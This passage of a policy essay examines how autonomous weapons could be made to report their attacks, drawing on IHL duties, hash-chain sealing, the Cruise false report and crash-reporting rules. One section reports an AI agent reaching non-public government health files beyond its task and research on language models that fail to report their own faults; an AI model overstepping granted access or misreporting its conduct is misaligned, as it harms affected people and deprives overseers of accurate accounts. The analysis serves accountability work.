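In the timing example, the officer takes three minutes to decide. Someone who has been doing other work while the weapon attacks by itself may need longer. Hawley says that operators who are out of the loop notice problems later and take longer to intervene, but he gives no measurements.

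Experiments support him. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) had people do a navigation task with an expert system, a program that recommended decisions, and then made the program fail. People who had understood less of what was going on while the program worked took longer to decide once it had failed. Those who had kept more control over the decisions lost less of their understanding. The researchers thought people lost understanding mainly because they had gone from working through a problem to watching a machine do it.

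Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014), in *Transition to manual*, studied drivers in a simulator as an automated car handed back control. The drivers took around 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again, whether the handover came at regular intervals or because they had looked away from the road for too long. They were sitting in the car with the road in front of them, whereas the officer in the example must understand an event that happened several minutes ago and perhaps 50 kilometres away. But the officer doesn't have to steer anything and only has to decide whether to stop the weapon. Neither experiment therefore shows how long that decision would take.

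A naval accident gives a closer comparison, although people made the decision to fire. In December 2024 the US cruiser *Gettysburg* fired at two American F/A-18s in the Red Sea, hitting one and narrowly missing the other. Both aviators in the first jet ejected safely. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), which summarises the Navy's investigation, reports that someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement. If the officer in the timing example took five minutes to decide, the drone would make seven more attacks instead of six.

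The crew also believed that the data network linking ships and aircraft and the system for identifying friendly aircraft were working, though both had suffered regular outages. Breaking Defense (2025) reports that investigators blamed crew members for relying too much on the ship's technology and for not voicing concerns. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) also cites a lack of joint training between the cruiser and the rest of the carrier's group.

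Commanders can reduce the delay by making part of the decision in advance. A standing order might require whoever receives the reports to stop every weapon running the same software if one of them hits a vehicle of a forbidden type, or if friendly forces say they are under attack. That person would then only need to recognise that one of these things had happened, and could work out the reason while the weapons were idle. Some stops would be unnecessary, and on a busy front the commander might have to accept several a day.

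### Legal duties that depend on information

People already have duties under international humanitarian law that they can't carry out unless they know what a weapon is doing or has done. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or has special protection, or that the expected harm to civilians would be excessive. *Precautions in attack*, published by the International Committee of the Red Cross, likewise says that attackers must cancel an attack once it becomes apparent that it is unlawful. The United States has not joined the Protocol, but *Out of the Loop* (Schmitt and Thurnher, 2013) considers most of its rules on the conduct of hostilities binding as customary law.

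Facts can't become apparent to a commander who receives no information. How much a report helps depends partly on what counts as an attack. If a drone's whole patrol is one attack, the commander may have to suspend the rest of it after learning that the drone has hit a civilian lorry. If each engagement is a separate attack, it is too late to cancel the first, but the commander must take the mistake into account before allowing another. *IHL principle of precautions in attack*, from the Swedish aid organisation Diakonia, explains that forces can't rely only on earlier estimates of civilian harm and must consider changes on the ground. A report that the weapon confuses lorries with launchers is relevant to the next estimate.

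Other duties apply after fighting. Article 15 of the First Geneva Convention requires the parties to take all possible measures to search for and collect the wounded and sick without delay, particularly after an engagement. Article 18 of the Second Convention has a similar rule for the shipwrecked, wounded and sick at sea. Both mainly protect members of armed forces. For wounded civilians, the Fourth Convention requires parties to help the search only as far as military considerations allow.

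To help rescuers, a report needs little more than a time and a place. Suppose an uncrewed boat sinks a small vessel at night and leaves its crew in the water. If they drift at half a metre a second, they will be 300 metres away after ten minutes and almost 11 kilometres away after six hours. A full record that arrives the next morning may help investigators but will probably come too late to save the crew. Even a state that can't safely send its own rescuers could pass the position to a neutral ship. The duty to search applies after lawful attacks too, so rescuers don't have to wait for anyone to decide whether the weapon made a mistake.

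Article 87 of Additional Protocol I also requires commanders to prevent breaches of the law and, where necessary, to suppress and report them. A commander who learns that subordinates have committed or are about to commit a breach must act, which can include disciplinary or criminal proceedings. Under Article 86, superiors can be responsible if they knew of a subordinate's breach, or had information that should have enabled them to conclude that one was happening or about to happen, and didn't take all feasible measures to prevent or punish it.

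A weapon isn't a subordinate and can't commit a crime, so a report that it hit the wrong lorry doesn't by itself prove that anyone broke the law. People's actions after the report may be easier to judge. Suppose a commander receives three reports in a week that drones running model 3.1 have attacked lorries carrying pipes. If the commander lets operators keep launching the same drones over the same road, a fourth attack would be hard to describe as an accident.

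Leaving the reports unopened may not protect the commander from responsibility, because Article 86 covers information that superiors had as well as what they knew. A court might be more forgiving if the three relevant reports lay among 200 others that looked much the same. The risk of being held responsible gives a careless commander a reason to prefer weapons that report nothing, and a duty to report would take away that choice.

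### Whether review afterwards can be enough

Governments and lawyers disagree about whether judgement before activation and review afterwards can make up for the absence of a person during the attack. Schmitt and Thurnher, who taught at the US Naval War College, argue that even a fully autonomous weapon involves humans, because people have to set its parameters and decide to use it in a particular place. They think existing law already forbids some conceivable autonomous weapons and limits the use of others, so a complete ban would be unjustified. They also say that some of these weapons might harm fewer civilians than the alternatives.

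The US directive on autonomous weapons requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require that judgement at the moment of each attack. On this view, reports after an attack help people make a better judgement before they next activate the weapon.

In *Losing Humanity* (2012), Human Rights Watch called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, arguing that they could not meet legal standards and would remove other safeguards for civilians, such as a soldier's compassion. In 2021, the ICRC recommended that states prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and restrict the others by target type, area, duration and scale. It also called for human supervision that allows people to intervene in time, which they can't do with a report that arrives after the attack.

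Much of the disagreement is about how well a person can predict, before activating a weapon, what it will encounter. The user of a deep-water mine such as CAPTOR could predict this quite well, but the user of a drone that searches a city for an hour can't know who will drive past. The longer the search and the busier the area, the more likely it is that the user's judgement will be out of date by the time the weapon fires.

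Schmitt and Thurnher also called a ban premature because no fully autonomous weapon had gone beyond the design stage. That is no longer a good argument if Ukraine's descriptions of Russian drones such as the V2U are accurate. Their concern about speed has held up better. Even Hawley, who criticizes Patriot, accepts that people could be overwhelmed if they had to handle a large missile attack one target at a time.

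Supporters of autonomous weapons can point out that people were present in the Patriot cases and still failed to prevent the shootdowns, so supervision alone does not guarantee safety. Opponents can reply that without those people, there would have been no chance of correcting the display. The Defense Science Board favoured more human control because Patriot was operating among so many friendly aircraft. It might reasonably have reached a different conclusion if the sky had held almost nothing but enemy missiles.

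Review after an attack can reduce harm from later attacks, but the army learns only after people have been hit in the first one. Relying on review is therefore much easier to defend for a weapon whose limits allow two more attacks before anyone can react than for one whose limits allow 200. People who believe on moral grounds that a person should decide before another person dies would still object, even if every report were prompt and complete.

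### Blame without control

A person required to receive reports could be blamed for attacks they had no power to prevent. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone" in her 2019 article *Moral Crumple Zones*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's comparison, the person nearest to a failed automated system absorbs the blame, even if they had little control, which protects the system and its makers.

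The Patriot inquiries only partly support her warning. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer who had ordered the launchers to ready, because he had not ended the engagement after launch. But according to The Washington Post, Central Command decided that nobody should face discipline over the F/A-18. Hawley thought the board's recommendation was unfair because it judged the officer in hindsight, and because the crews in both shootdowns had done what the Army trained them to do. He traced the problem to decisions that software engineers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that investigators found no negligence by the crew that shot down the Tornado, and that nobody faced charges or discipline.

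So there was pressure to blame an individual, but the military doesn't appear to have punished anyone for three deaths. Elish warns about blaming the wrong person, and these cases also raise the possibility that no one is blamed.

The *Gettysburg* case is different because the captain had the authority to decide and used it. The investigation found his decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent". Marine Corps Times reports that he lost his post in January 2025. The Washington Times (2025) reports that this came after a standard two-year tour and that the redacted investigation doesn't show whether the Navy dismissed him for cause. The fleet commander, Vice Admiral Wikoff, accepted some responsibility, writing that he had failed to assess the total risk in the carrier's group.

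The timing example helps separate what the officer controlled from what other people did. Even if the officer had decided instantly, the order would not have reached the drone until minute 10, after four more attacks. The officer's three minutes of thought account for at most the other two attacks. An investigator who saw only that the report arrived at minute 5 and the drone stopped at minute 13 might blame the officer for eight minutes of inaction. The log should therefore record when the report arrived, when the officer opened it, when the officer sent the order and when the drone received it.

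Responsibility for the four unavoidable attacks belongs mainly to whoever chose a drone with those delays and let it attack so many times. Elish's warning is therefore a reason to attach conditions to the duty to receive reports. The recipient needs the authority to stop the weapon without asking permission, a connection that can carry the order, and few enough weapons to follow. Superiors should not punish the recipient for a cautious stop that later proves unnecessary, or the recipient will hesitate the next time. If a commander keeps the power to stop the weapon, urgent reports should go directly to that commander, because passing them through a junior officer would add another delay.

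## Checking that reports are true and complete

A commander who grounds every drone running model 3.1 is trusting the reports about that model. In the sample record, the drone's entry listed a lorry as a missile launcher, although no one had tampered with the record or left anything out. Reports can also fail because the machine omits an attack, someone alters the record afterwards, or the organisation holding the record passes on only part of it. A check that works against one of these failures can be useless against another.

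| What goes wrong | Example | Check | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The machine misperceives something and its report repeats the mistake | The report lists a lorry as a missile launcher | A sensor that doesn't share the weapon's software | Attacks that no other sensor could observe |
| The machine leaves something out | A unit has used 12 missiles and received 11 notices | Comparing ammunition spent with engagements reported | Mistakes in the engagements it did report |
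| Someone alters the record | An officer changes the time of an attack | A tamper-evident record | Anything that was false from the start |
| The organisation passes on only part of the record | A ministry releases a summary and keeps the video | Access for outsiders to the record itself | Records that outsiders don't know exist |

A second sensor helps only if it fails for different reasons than the weapon does. Suppose analysts compare all 200 engagements in the earlier example with pictures from a separate aircraft, and can recognise 90% of wrong engagements. They would expect to find nine of the ten errors. If they instead ran the aircraft's pictures through the weapon's recognition model, the two sources would share most of their errors, as the Patriot batteries' reports probably did in 2003.

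An inspector can check a gun's reports by counting ammunition, as with missiles, provided the recorder logs the rounds in each burst. If a gun starts the day with 1,500 rounds and ends it with 1,140, and its reports describe four bursts of 75, 60 rounds are missing from the reports. The count should come from whoever runs the ammunition store, since the operator may have something to hide. For one-way drones, the count gives only an upper limit on the number of attacks, because some of the drones that never came back crashed without attacking anything. A laser uses no ammunition, so it would need a sealed meter on its power supply.

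### Sealing a record with a hash chain

A tamper-evident record relies on a hash, a calculation that turns a file of any length into a short code. The same file always gives the same code, and changing one bit of the file changes the code. With a good hash, nobody can practically recover the file from the code or construct another file with the same code. SHA-256, a common choice, produces a 256-bit code, usually written as 64 characters.

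In a hash chain, the calculation of each entry's code also includes the previous entry's code. Suppose a drone attacks three times on one patrol, and its record contains only the time of each attack, written as a number. To calculate an entry's code, the recorder adds the time to the previous code, squares the total and keeps the last four digits. This toy hash is far too weak for real use, but real hashes are chained in the same way.

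1. The first attack is at 14:11. There is no earlier seal, so the recorder squares 1411 and gets 1,990,921. The seal is 0921.
2. The second attack is at 14:39. The recorder adds 1439 and 0921, squares 2360 and gets 5,569,600. The seal is 9600.
3. The third attack is at 14:57. The recorder adds 1457 and 9600, squares 11,057 and gets 122,257,249. The seal is 7249.

The drone sends the last seal, 7249, to an office outside the unit. Suppose the drone had received an order to abort at 14:35, four minutes before the second attack. Someone in the unit later changes 14:39 to 14:32, so that the attack appears to have come before the order. An inspector who repeats the calculation now gets 6609 for the second seal and 0356 for the third. Since the office holds 7249, the inspector knows that the record has changed. Deleting the second entry would give a final seal of 4884, which doesn't match either.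 If the office had received all three seals, the inspector would also know that the mismatch starts at the second entry.

Without the copy held outside the unit, a person with control of the recorder could change the time, recalculate every later seal and leave a chain that is consistent but false. They could also delete the third entry, because the first two form a valid chain by themselves. A real seal takes up 32 bytes, so a drone could include one in each status message without adding much data. But if a drone keeps its radio off until it lands, whoever reaches it first could rewrite the record of the whole patrol before the drone sends any seals.

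A matching seal proves that nobody has changed the record since the seal went out, but not that the record was true to begin with. The record of the attack on the lorry would pass, with "launcher 0.91" unchanged. The record of a drone that made a fourth attack and never logged it would also pass, because the chain covers only the entries that the recorder received.

### Sealed records that a treaty body can open

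Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, proposed using hashes to let an international organisation check individual attacks. They wrote for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics who want limits on military robots. Their treaty would ban autonomous weapons, apart from some supervised defences against incoming fire, but allow remotely controlled ones. They recognised that a software change might be enough to make a remotely controlled weapon autonomous, and that inspectors could never prove that no such software existed. So they looked for a way to show, after an attack, that a person had ordered it.

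The operator's console would record the video and data on screen, the commands, a view of the operator's hands on the controls, and codes that identify the operator and commander. The state would keep the data from just before and during the command to attack as the engagement record. A "glass box", with hardware and software open to inspection, would store only a hash of that record and the time of the command. Inspectors would visit periodically to check the boxes and download their contents.

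A second glass box would go on the weapon. It would detect a launch or a shot by itself or from a signal the weapon provides. It would then store the time and a hash of the weapon's data. It would also receive the code from the console. If the console's time came after the shot, the command could not have caused the shot.

The box on the weapon is the more useful of the two for a reporting duty, because there is no console command to record when an autonomous weapon is out of contact. A box that senses the launch independently can catch an attack that the weapon's software failed to log, which a hash chain can't do. But a one-way drone destroys its box, so it has to send the hash by radio before impact.

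If the treaty organisation had enough evidence to suspect an illegal attack, it could ask the state for its record. The state would reveal the relevant details, and the organisation would compare them with the hash. Because the organisation would need evidence before asking, an attack without witnesses could escape review, as it could under reporting on request.

Governments will object that engagement records reveal where their forces were, what their weapons can recognise and what can fool those weapons. Gubrud and Altmann answer that the organisation would hold no records, and that anyone who broke into its database would find "only strings of gibberish".

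The answer is mostly right, but each hash is stored with a time, so the database would show when and how often a state had attacked. That information would be old by the time inspectors collected it, however. Short entries are also easier to uncover than Gubrud and Altmann suggest. An eight-digit grid position has 100 million possible values, and an ordinary computer could hash all of them within minutes to find the match. A recorder can prevent this by adding a long random number to each entry before hashing it.

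A single hash of a whole record can be checked only against the whole record. If the recorder hashes each field separately, a state can hand over the time, the mission limits and the software version while withholding the images. Investigators would know that the images existed and that the state had withheld them, but in the lorry case they would need the images most.

A state could also claim to have lost the record. The hash would show that it once had one, and a treaty could treat the loss as a breach in itself. It is less clear why a state would accept any of this. Gubrud and Altmann, who describe the scheme as initial thinking, assume that members would allow on-site inspections if the inspections revealed little and didn't cost too much. That assumption probably holds best for states that expect false accusations, since sealed records would let them prove their innocence.

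### What Cruise knew and what it reported

An organisation can hold an accurate record and still file a false report. Cruise, a San Francisco robotaxi company mostly owned by General Motors, did this after an accident on 2 October 2023. A car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which ran over her and stopped. According to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, the car's detection system did not register that she was underneath. The car then tried to pull over and dragged her more than 20 feet (6 metres).

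Raw sensor data can reveal mistakes that are missing from the machine's interpretation of events. The car's software had missed her, but its cameras filmed the dragging. If investigators had relied only on what the software detected, they might have concluded that the car made a routine stop at the roadside.

Cruise (2024) published an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which reconstructed what the company knew during the night.

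| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 October, about 9:29 pm | The accident happens. Within minutes Cruise has a 14-second video, which ends before the dragging |
| 3 October, 12:53 am | Cruise posts a press statement that omits the dragging, which its writers don't yet know about |
| 2:14 am | A 45-second video from nine cameras, including the dragging, becomes available, but no employee receives a notification |
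| 3:45 am | An engineer, working from other data, tells colleagues that the car moved with the pedestrian under it |
| 6:28 am | Employees receive a link to the full video |
| Later that day | Cruise meets regulators and sends its first written report |

More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before those meetings. Cruise planned to play the full video and let the officials ask about it, so nobody mentioned the dragging. In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video clearly and in full.

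That afternoon, Cruise sent a written report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety. The report had to describe events before, during and after the crash, but Cruise left out the dragging. It gave NHTSA the full video the same day, but its second report, ten days after the accident, also left out the dragging. Cruise disclosed it in an updated report the following month, according to Products Liability Law Reporter.

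NHTSA says it discovered Cruise's omission by watching the video it had requested. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it learned about the dragging from another government agency. A regulator that receives only summaries is unlikely to notice what they omit, so outside access has to include the underlying record.

Accounts of Cruise's motives conflict. The law firm Quinn Emanuel read more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current or former employees and contractors, and concluded that the evidence didn't establish that Cruise intended to mislead regulators. It blamed poor leadership, an "us versus them" mentality and a fixation on correcting news stories that wrongly held Cruise responsible for the first collision. Employees also pointed out that they had discussed the dragging fully with the city's police, fire and transport departments that day. But Cruise and General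 Motors were the firm's clients, and it did not interview the regulators. In November 2024, Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation.

Prosecutors agreed to defer the case against Cruise for three years in return for a $500,000 fine, cooperation, a compliance programme and annual reports. NHTSA separately obtained a $1.5 million penalty and at least two years of closer oversight, with quarterly meetings and regular reports on software updates and traffic violations. The loss of business probably hurt Cruise more than the fines. California suspended its driverless permit on 24 October 2023, and Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars, as Newsday reported.

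The lawyers found two gaps in Cruise's records. The incident database showed who had opened it but not whether they had looked at particular photographs, including some that showed how far the car had moved. A forensic review couldn't establish which video the company had played to the Department of Motor Vehicles. An army can avoid both problems by logging each file someone opens and keeping an exact copy of whatever it shows to outsiders.

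### The US crash-reporting order

Cruise had to send those written reports under a standing order that NHTSA first issued in June 2021. The version in force at the time of the accident required a company to report a serious crash within one day of learning about it, and to send an update on the tenth day after the crash. The law firm Sidley describes those deadlines in *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*. Under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which took effect on 16 June 2025, companies have five days.

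Companies must report a crash within five days if it kills someone or sends someone to hospital, if a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user, or if an airbag deploys. For self-driving vehicles, they must also report tow-aways within five days and less serious crashes monthly. The order covers any crash in which the automation was active during the crash or the 30 seconds before it, so it still applies if the system hands back control one second before impact. A similar window for weapons would cover a drone that an operator takes over just before it strikes.

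The deadline runs from when the company receives notice of the crash from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, even if it has not verified the facts. If an army had the same rule, its deadline would run from when it received a village's complaint, even if the weapon had sent nothing. Companies must also send an update by the middle of the following month if they learn material new information for the narrative or certain other fields. Late, incomplete or untruthful reports can bring civil penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

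NHTSA's May notice, *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), keeps the order in this form and mentions a plan to make it a permanent regulation. The agency says its changes have cut needless paperwork, and it now estimates the total burden at 19,208 hours a year. Two of these cuts would weaken a similar reporting duty for weapons.

One cut is that companies no longer file a monthly report when they have had no crashes. This saves time, but a company's silence may now mean either that it had no crashes or that it didn't report them. A military unit should have to state that it made no autonomous engagements in a given week, because a commander who signs a false statement is easier to hold responsible than one who sends nothing. The other cut is that when more than one company is responsible for a vehicle, only one has to report a crash, unless another has materially different information.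 With weapons, it would be better for the operator's unit and whoever maintains the recorder to report separately, since comparing their accounts may expose something that one of them left out.

NHTSA also declined requests to add near misses, citing the extra work. It can still learn about problems from drivers' complaints and news reports. An autonomous weapon that nearly attacks a school bus behind enemy lines is unlikely to lead to a complaint or a news report.

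The order lets companies claim confidentiality for three items: the version of the automation, whether the vehicle was operating in the conditions its designers intended, and the narrative. NHTSA sees all three even if the public doesn't. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* objects that narratives can help researchers and the public understand how a crash occurred. The objection is reasonable, but the order at least separates secrecy towards the public from secrecy towards the inspector. Armies often have good reasons to keep information from the public, but much weaker reasons to keep it from an inspector with a security clearance.

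### Whether a machine can be trained to own up

Much of this checking would be unnecessary if machines reliably reported their own faults. Most of the evidence on whether they can do this comes from language models, because people can question these models about their behaviour.

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested whether models could predict their own behaviour. Across nine evaluations, the researchers measured how often a model behaved in certain ways under different conditions, then asked it to predict those rates. The correlation between its predictions and its behaviour was 0.04, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Showing the model the exact test items raised this to 0.24. When the researchers asked the same question about "capable AI agents in general", the correlation was 0.28. Other models' answers about themselves also predicted the model's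 behaviour at least as well as its own answers did. The model's answers about itself therefore seem to have drawn on general knowledge of how AI systems behave.

The most advanced models showed no detectable improvement in self-knowledge. Training a model on records of its own behaviour improved some narrow predictions, but it also changed the behaviour the model was predicting.

This result concerns forecasts, so it matters more for approving a weapon than for checking its reports. If a weapon contained a language model, testers would learn very little from asking it whether it would attack an ambulance. They would learn more by putting a mock ambulance on the test range.

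A developer can train a model to confess faults in its past actions. After each task, the model writes a separate account of whether it followed its instructions, and the developer rewards that account only for accuracy. In principle, admitting a fault then does not lower the model's score for the task. But the developer must know what happened to reward accuracy, so the training covers only faults that someone can already detect. It is uncertain how well the training carries over to other faults.

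Further training may also weaken this habit, since it changed how often the small models tested by Feng and colleagues reported their failures. At the rates they found, between one and seven of the ten wrong engagements would not be reported as mistakes. Software that reported every mistake it registered would still not have helped with the lorry, because it had not registered one.

Many weapons have no component that could knowingly disclose or hide what the weapon did. In a cheap drone, the recognition model produces scores, and the drone sends a notice when a switch closes or a dive begins. If the drone fails to report something, the cause is more likely to be a broken switch or a badly chosen threshold than anything resembling concealment. The experiments on language models are more relevant to a weapon that uses such a model to plan its mission or write its report in prose. Even there,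 the percentages won't transfer, because the tasks and the training differ so much, but the experiments do give a reason not to accept a model's account of its own conduct as the only evidence.

### Ninety-two days to the prime minister's office

How people handle the AI agent records they hold may be a better guide to what armies would do. On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending gained access to non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages that the government later released to parliament to reconstruct what followed.

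| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gains access | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the problem, informs the country's digital intelligence agency and takes the portal offline | 88 |
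| 17 September | The minister's advisers receive a briefing | 90 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |

OpenAI found the incident in a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The company already had a record of what the agent had done, but up to 54 days passed before its security team documented the breach. The next 29 days or more are harder to excuse, because by then the team knew about the breach. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said he was deeply disappointed by the delay, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). He also said an investigation would examine why the government's own systems had failed to detect the breach. The government had no reason to ask OpenAI for anything until the email came.

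The government caused the last nine days of the delay. OpenAI had written to an address meant for security tip-offs from the public, which staff checked once a day, and nobody saw the message for almost 36 hours. The agency then rated the incident as low in impact. A reporting duty should name the recipient and set a deadline for passing the report on, because a report can reach the right organisation and still take days to reach the person who needs it.

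OpenAI said its review had found no evidence of access to patient records. Services Australia's security team went through the agency's own logs to check that the agent had done no more than OpenAI's notification described. That is the right way to test a report for completeness, and it was possible only because the agency had logs that OpenAI did not control.

The released messages also show that the recipient of a report may want secrecy as much as the sender. Government staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. The agency's head of information security wrote that he would seek an agreement to publish nothing without mutual consent. If a weapon's operator and the commander who receives its reports can make the same agreement, neither will tell anyone outside the army about a mistake. Someone independent of both therefore needs the right to see the record.

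The comparison with weapons has limits. An army launches far fewer weapons than OpenAI runs agents, so it has much less to search through, and a strike leaves wreckage that other people can find. But an army that hits civilians on the far side of the front would have to admit it to an enemy, whereas OpenAI only had to write to a friendly government.

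## Writing the duty into law and military rules

News of the Medicare breach took nine days to get from a shared mailbox to the Australian prime minister's office. A law requiring weapons to report what they did can prevent delays like that only if it assigns particular people to send, read and pass on each report.

### Who owes the duty and who receives the report

The defence ministry decides which weapons to buy, so it can be required to field only weapons that report. The commander decides when to use them, and can be required to wait until someone is ready to receive their reports. The operator or another assigned officer then has to read the reports and pass them on.

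The duty is harder to impose on manufacturers, because the Geneva text on autonomous weapons doesn't mention companies when it lists who has obligations under international humanitarian law. A ministry can bind them by contract, for example by refusing to pay for drones that fail a reporting test. At the Geneva talks in September 2026, a lawyer for the group IHLYI argued that people who design, program or test these weapons could also be individually responsible if their conduct meets the standards for responsibility under international law (automatic transcript, United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026).

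A law that puts the whole duty on "the state" gives no officer a task that a superior can check. But if the law puts the whole duty on the operator, the operator takes the blame for failures they had little control over, which Elish called a moral crumple zone. Operators don't choose the recorder, the transmitter or how many weapons they have to follow.

Reports also have to reach people who will use them for different purposes.

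| Recipient | What they need | How soon | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Time, place and target type of each attack | Seconds or minutes | Stop the weapon, call for help |
| Commander | The same notices, and patterns across many weapons | Minutes if urgent, otherwise the same day | Ground a software version, change the limits, open an inquiry |
| Legislature | Totals, harm to civilians, weapons that break the rules | Every few months, with serious cases sooner | Change the law, refuse money, question ministers |
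| Outside body | Access to the sealed record | On request, for years afterwards | Test whether the army's account is true |

If the law requires the weapon to report only to its operator, the army will be checking itself. But reports sent only to the legislature would arrive long after anyone could have stopped the weapon.

### What mine law requires people to disclose

A mine attacks without an operator when a ship, vehicle or person sets it off, so states had to decide long ago what people must disclose about a weapon nobody is watching.

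The Eighth Hague Convention of 1907 covers automatic contact mines at sea. If a state stops watching its anchored mines, it must notify shipowners and other governments of the danger zones "as soon as military exigencies permit".

The comparable rules for landmines are in the 1996 Amended Protocol II to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The CCW is a 1980 treaty whose protocols also cover incendiary weapons and blinding lasers (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). Armies must record where they lay minefields and keep the records. When active hostilities end, they must use the records to protect civilians, and must give the other side and the UN Secretary-General information about minefields in areas they no longer control.

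These records show where the weapons are but not what they did. A state could comply fully and never learn that one of its mines had sunk a fishing boat. This omission matters less for mines than for drones, because a mine normally stays where people put it, so its recorded position is also where it may do harm. A drone may attack anything along 50 kilometres of road, so a record of its launch site gives little information about what it attacked.

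An army could adapt the idea by recording the boundaries of every area where it let drones search for targets, and disclosing them when the fighting ends. Clearance teams could then search these areas for unexploded drones like those at Zaporizhzhia.

The 1907 deadline is a poor model because military exigencies can last as long as the war, and the rule has no fixed limit like the one on an aircraft's fire bell.

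### How traceability left the Geneva text

New international rules on autonomous weapons would most likely be another CCW protocol or a non-binding text agreed by the same states. The Group of Governmental Experts drafts the elements of such an instrument, and earlier versions included traceability, which means that people can reconstruct a system's actions and their causes.

The December 2025 text of the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems doesn't mention a duty to make weapons report what they did. It does say that states must have effective internal mechanisms to investigate, report and act on incidents that may involve violations of international humanitarian law, but that duty applies only once somebody knows about an incident. If a drone with no transmitter hits a lorry on an empty road, no one will open an investigation. Even if someone did, the text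 doesn't require the state to keep the data that investigators would need.

At the March 2026 session, Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of civil society groups, welcomed the statement that responsibility cannot pass to machines, but said that accountability depends on meaningful human control. In a separate statement, the coalition argued that adequately understanding a weapon's effects depends partly on traceability.

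The draft report of July 2026 brought traceability back in paragraph 39(c), which required the weapons' operation to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, according to the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). The ICRC wanted to keep the paragraph because, together with a ban on weapons whose effects people can't anticipate and limit, it put the existing prohibition on indiscriminate attacks into practical terms.

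On 2 September, delegations argued about the terms "traceability" and "explainability". Mexico, Peru and Spain supported traceability. According to the United Nations transcript, the United Kingdom said that traceability generally means the ability to reconstruct the data and decision logic behind a system's output, and has nothing to do with tracing a weapon back to an accountable decision-maker. Because this meaning is close to explainability, the UK suggested using only that word, though it didn't object to keeping both.

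The UK's definition is sound, but a system can be either traceable or explainable without being both. In the lorry case, a replay could reproduce the decision without explaining why training had gone wrong. A requirement to be explainable also doesn't oblige anyone to keep data, so another army might use software simple enough for anyone to explain and still have nothing to examine because the memory card burned with the drone.

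Utrecht University, speaking also for the Asia Pacific Institute for Law and Security, suggested avoiding the dispute over labels by writing the substance of each term into the relevant paragraph. For traceability, it proposed adding a sentence to the paragraph on investigations saying that states should retain records "such as operational logs" that let them recount and review how the weapons functioned. The sentence doesn't specify what the records must contain, set a deadline or name a recipient, and "should" makes it weaker than a firm obligation, but it would still have given investigators some records to use.

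The next day's draft didn't strengthen that paragraph. The group's chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, kept traceability and the other disputed terms and added clarification. But he told delegates that another paragraph, judging by its position the one on investigations, now contained only "the essence that is needed". He did not want it to interfere in states' internal matters, according to the United Nations transcript.

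The group dropped traceability from its text in the last hours of negotiation, which ended in the early hours of 5 September. Human Rights Watch reports that the adopted text does not mention predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability, and that certain states, including Russia and the United States, had insisted on changes to widely supported provisions. At a meeting the following week, Austria complained that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute.

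The duty to investigate incidents probably survived in some form. Human Rights Watch doesn't list it among the cuts, and the transcript of the later meeting, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, shows in den Bosch saying that the report contains measures on responsibility and accountability. Because the paragraph had already shrunk once, anyone who relies on it should quote the adopted wording. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists the final report as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3.

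Governments also disagree about how far any such duty extends. Ukraine argued on 2 September that the duty to investigate is customary law and doesn't fall solely within a state's internal jurisdiction. Peru could accept dropping the word "internal" from the text. Two days later, Türkiye took a narrower view, saying that the paragraphs containing "must" only restate obligations each state already has, and that nothing in the report requires states to share source code, training data or proprietary technologies, according to the United Nations transcript. If other states take the same view, an outside investigator could receive the record of the attack on the lorry and still be unable to replay the decision, because a replay requires the model file.

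### The decision of November 2026

The report went to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference in November, where the treaty's 128 parties decide by consensus. According to A News, they gave a group of governmental experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal nature, including whether it should be a binding protocol. They did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a significant achievement and said the path to a binding instrument was still open. The ICRC called it a missed opportunity.

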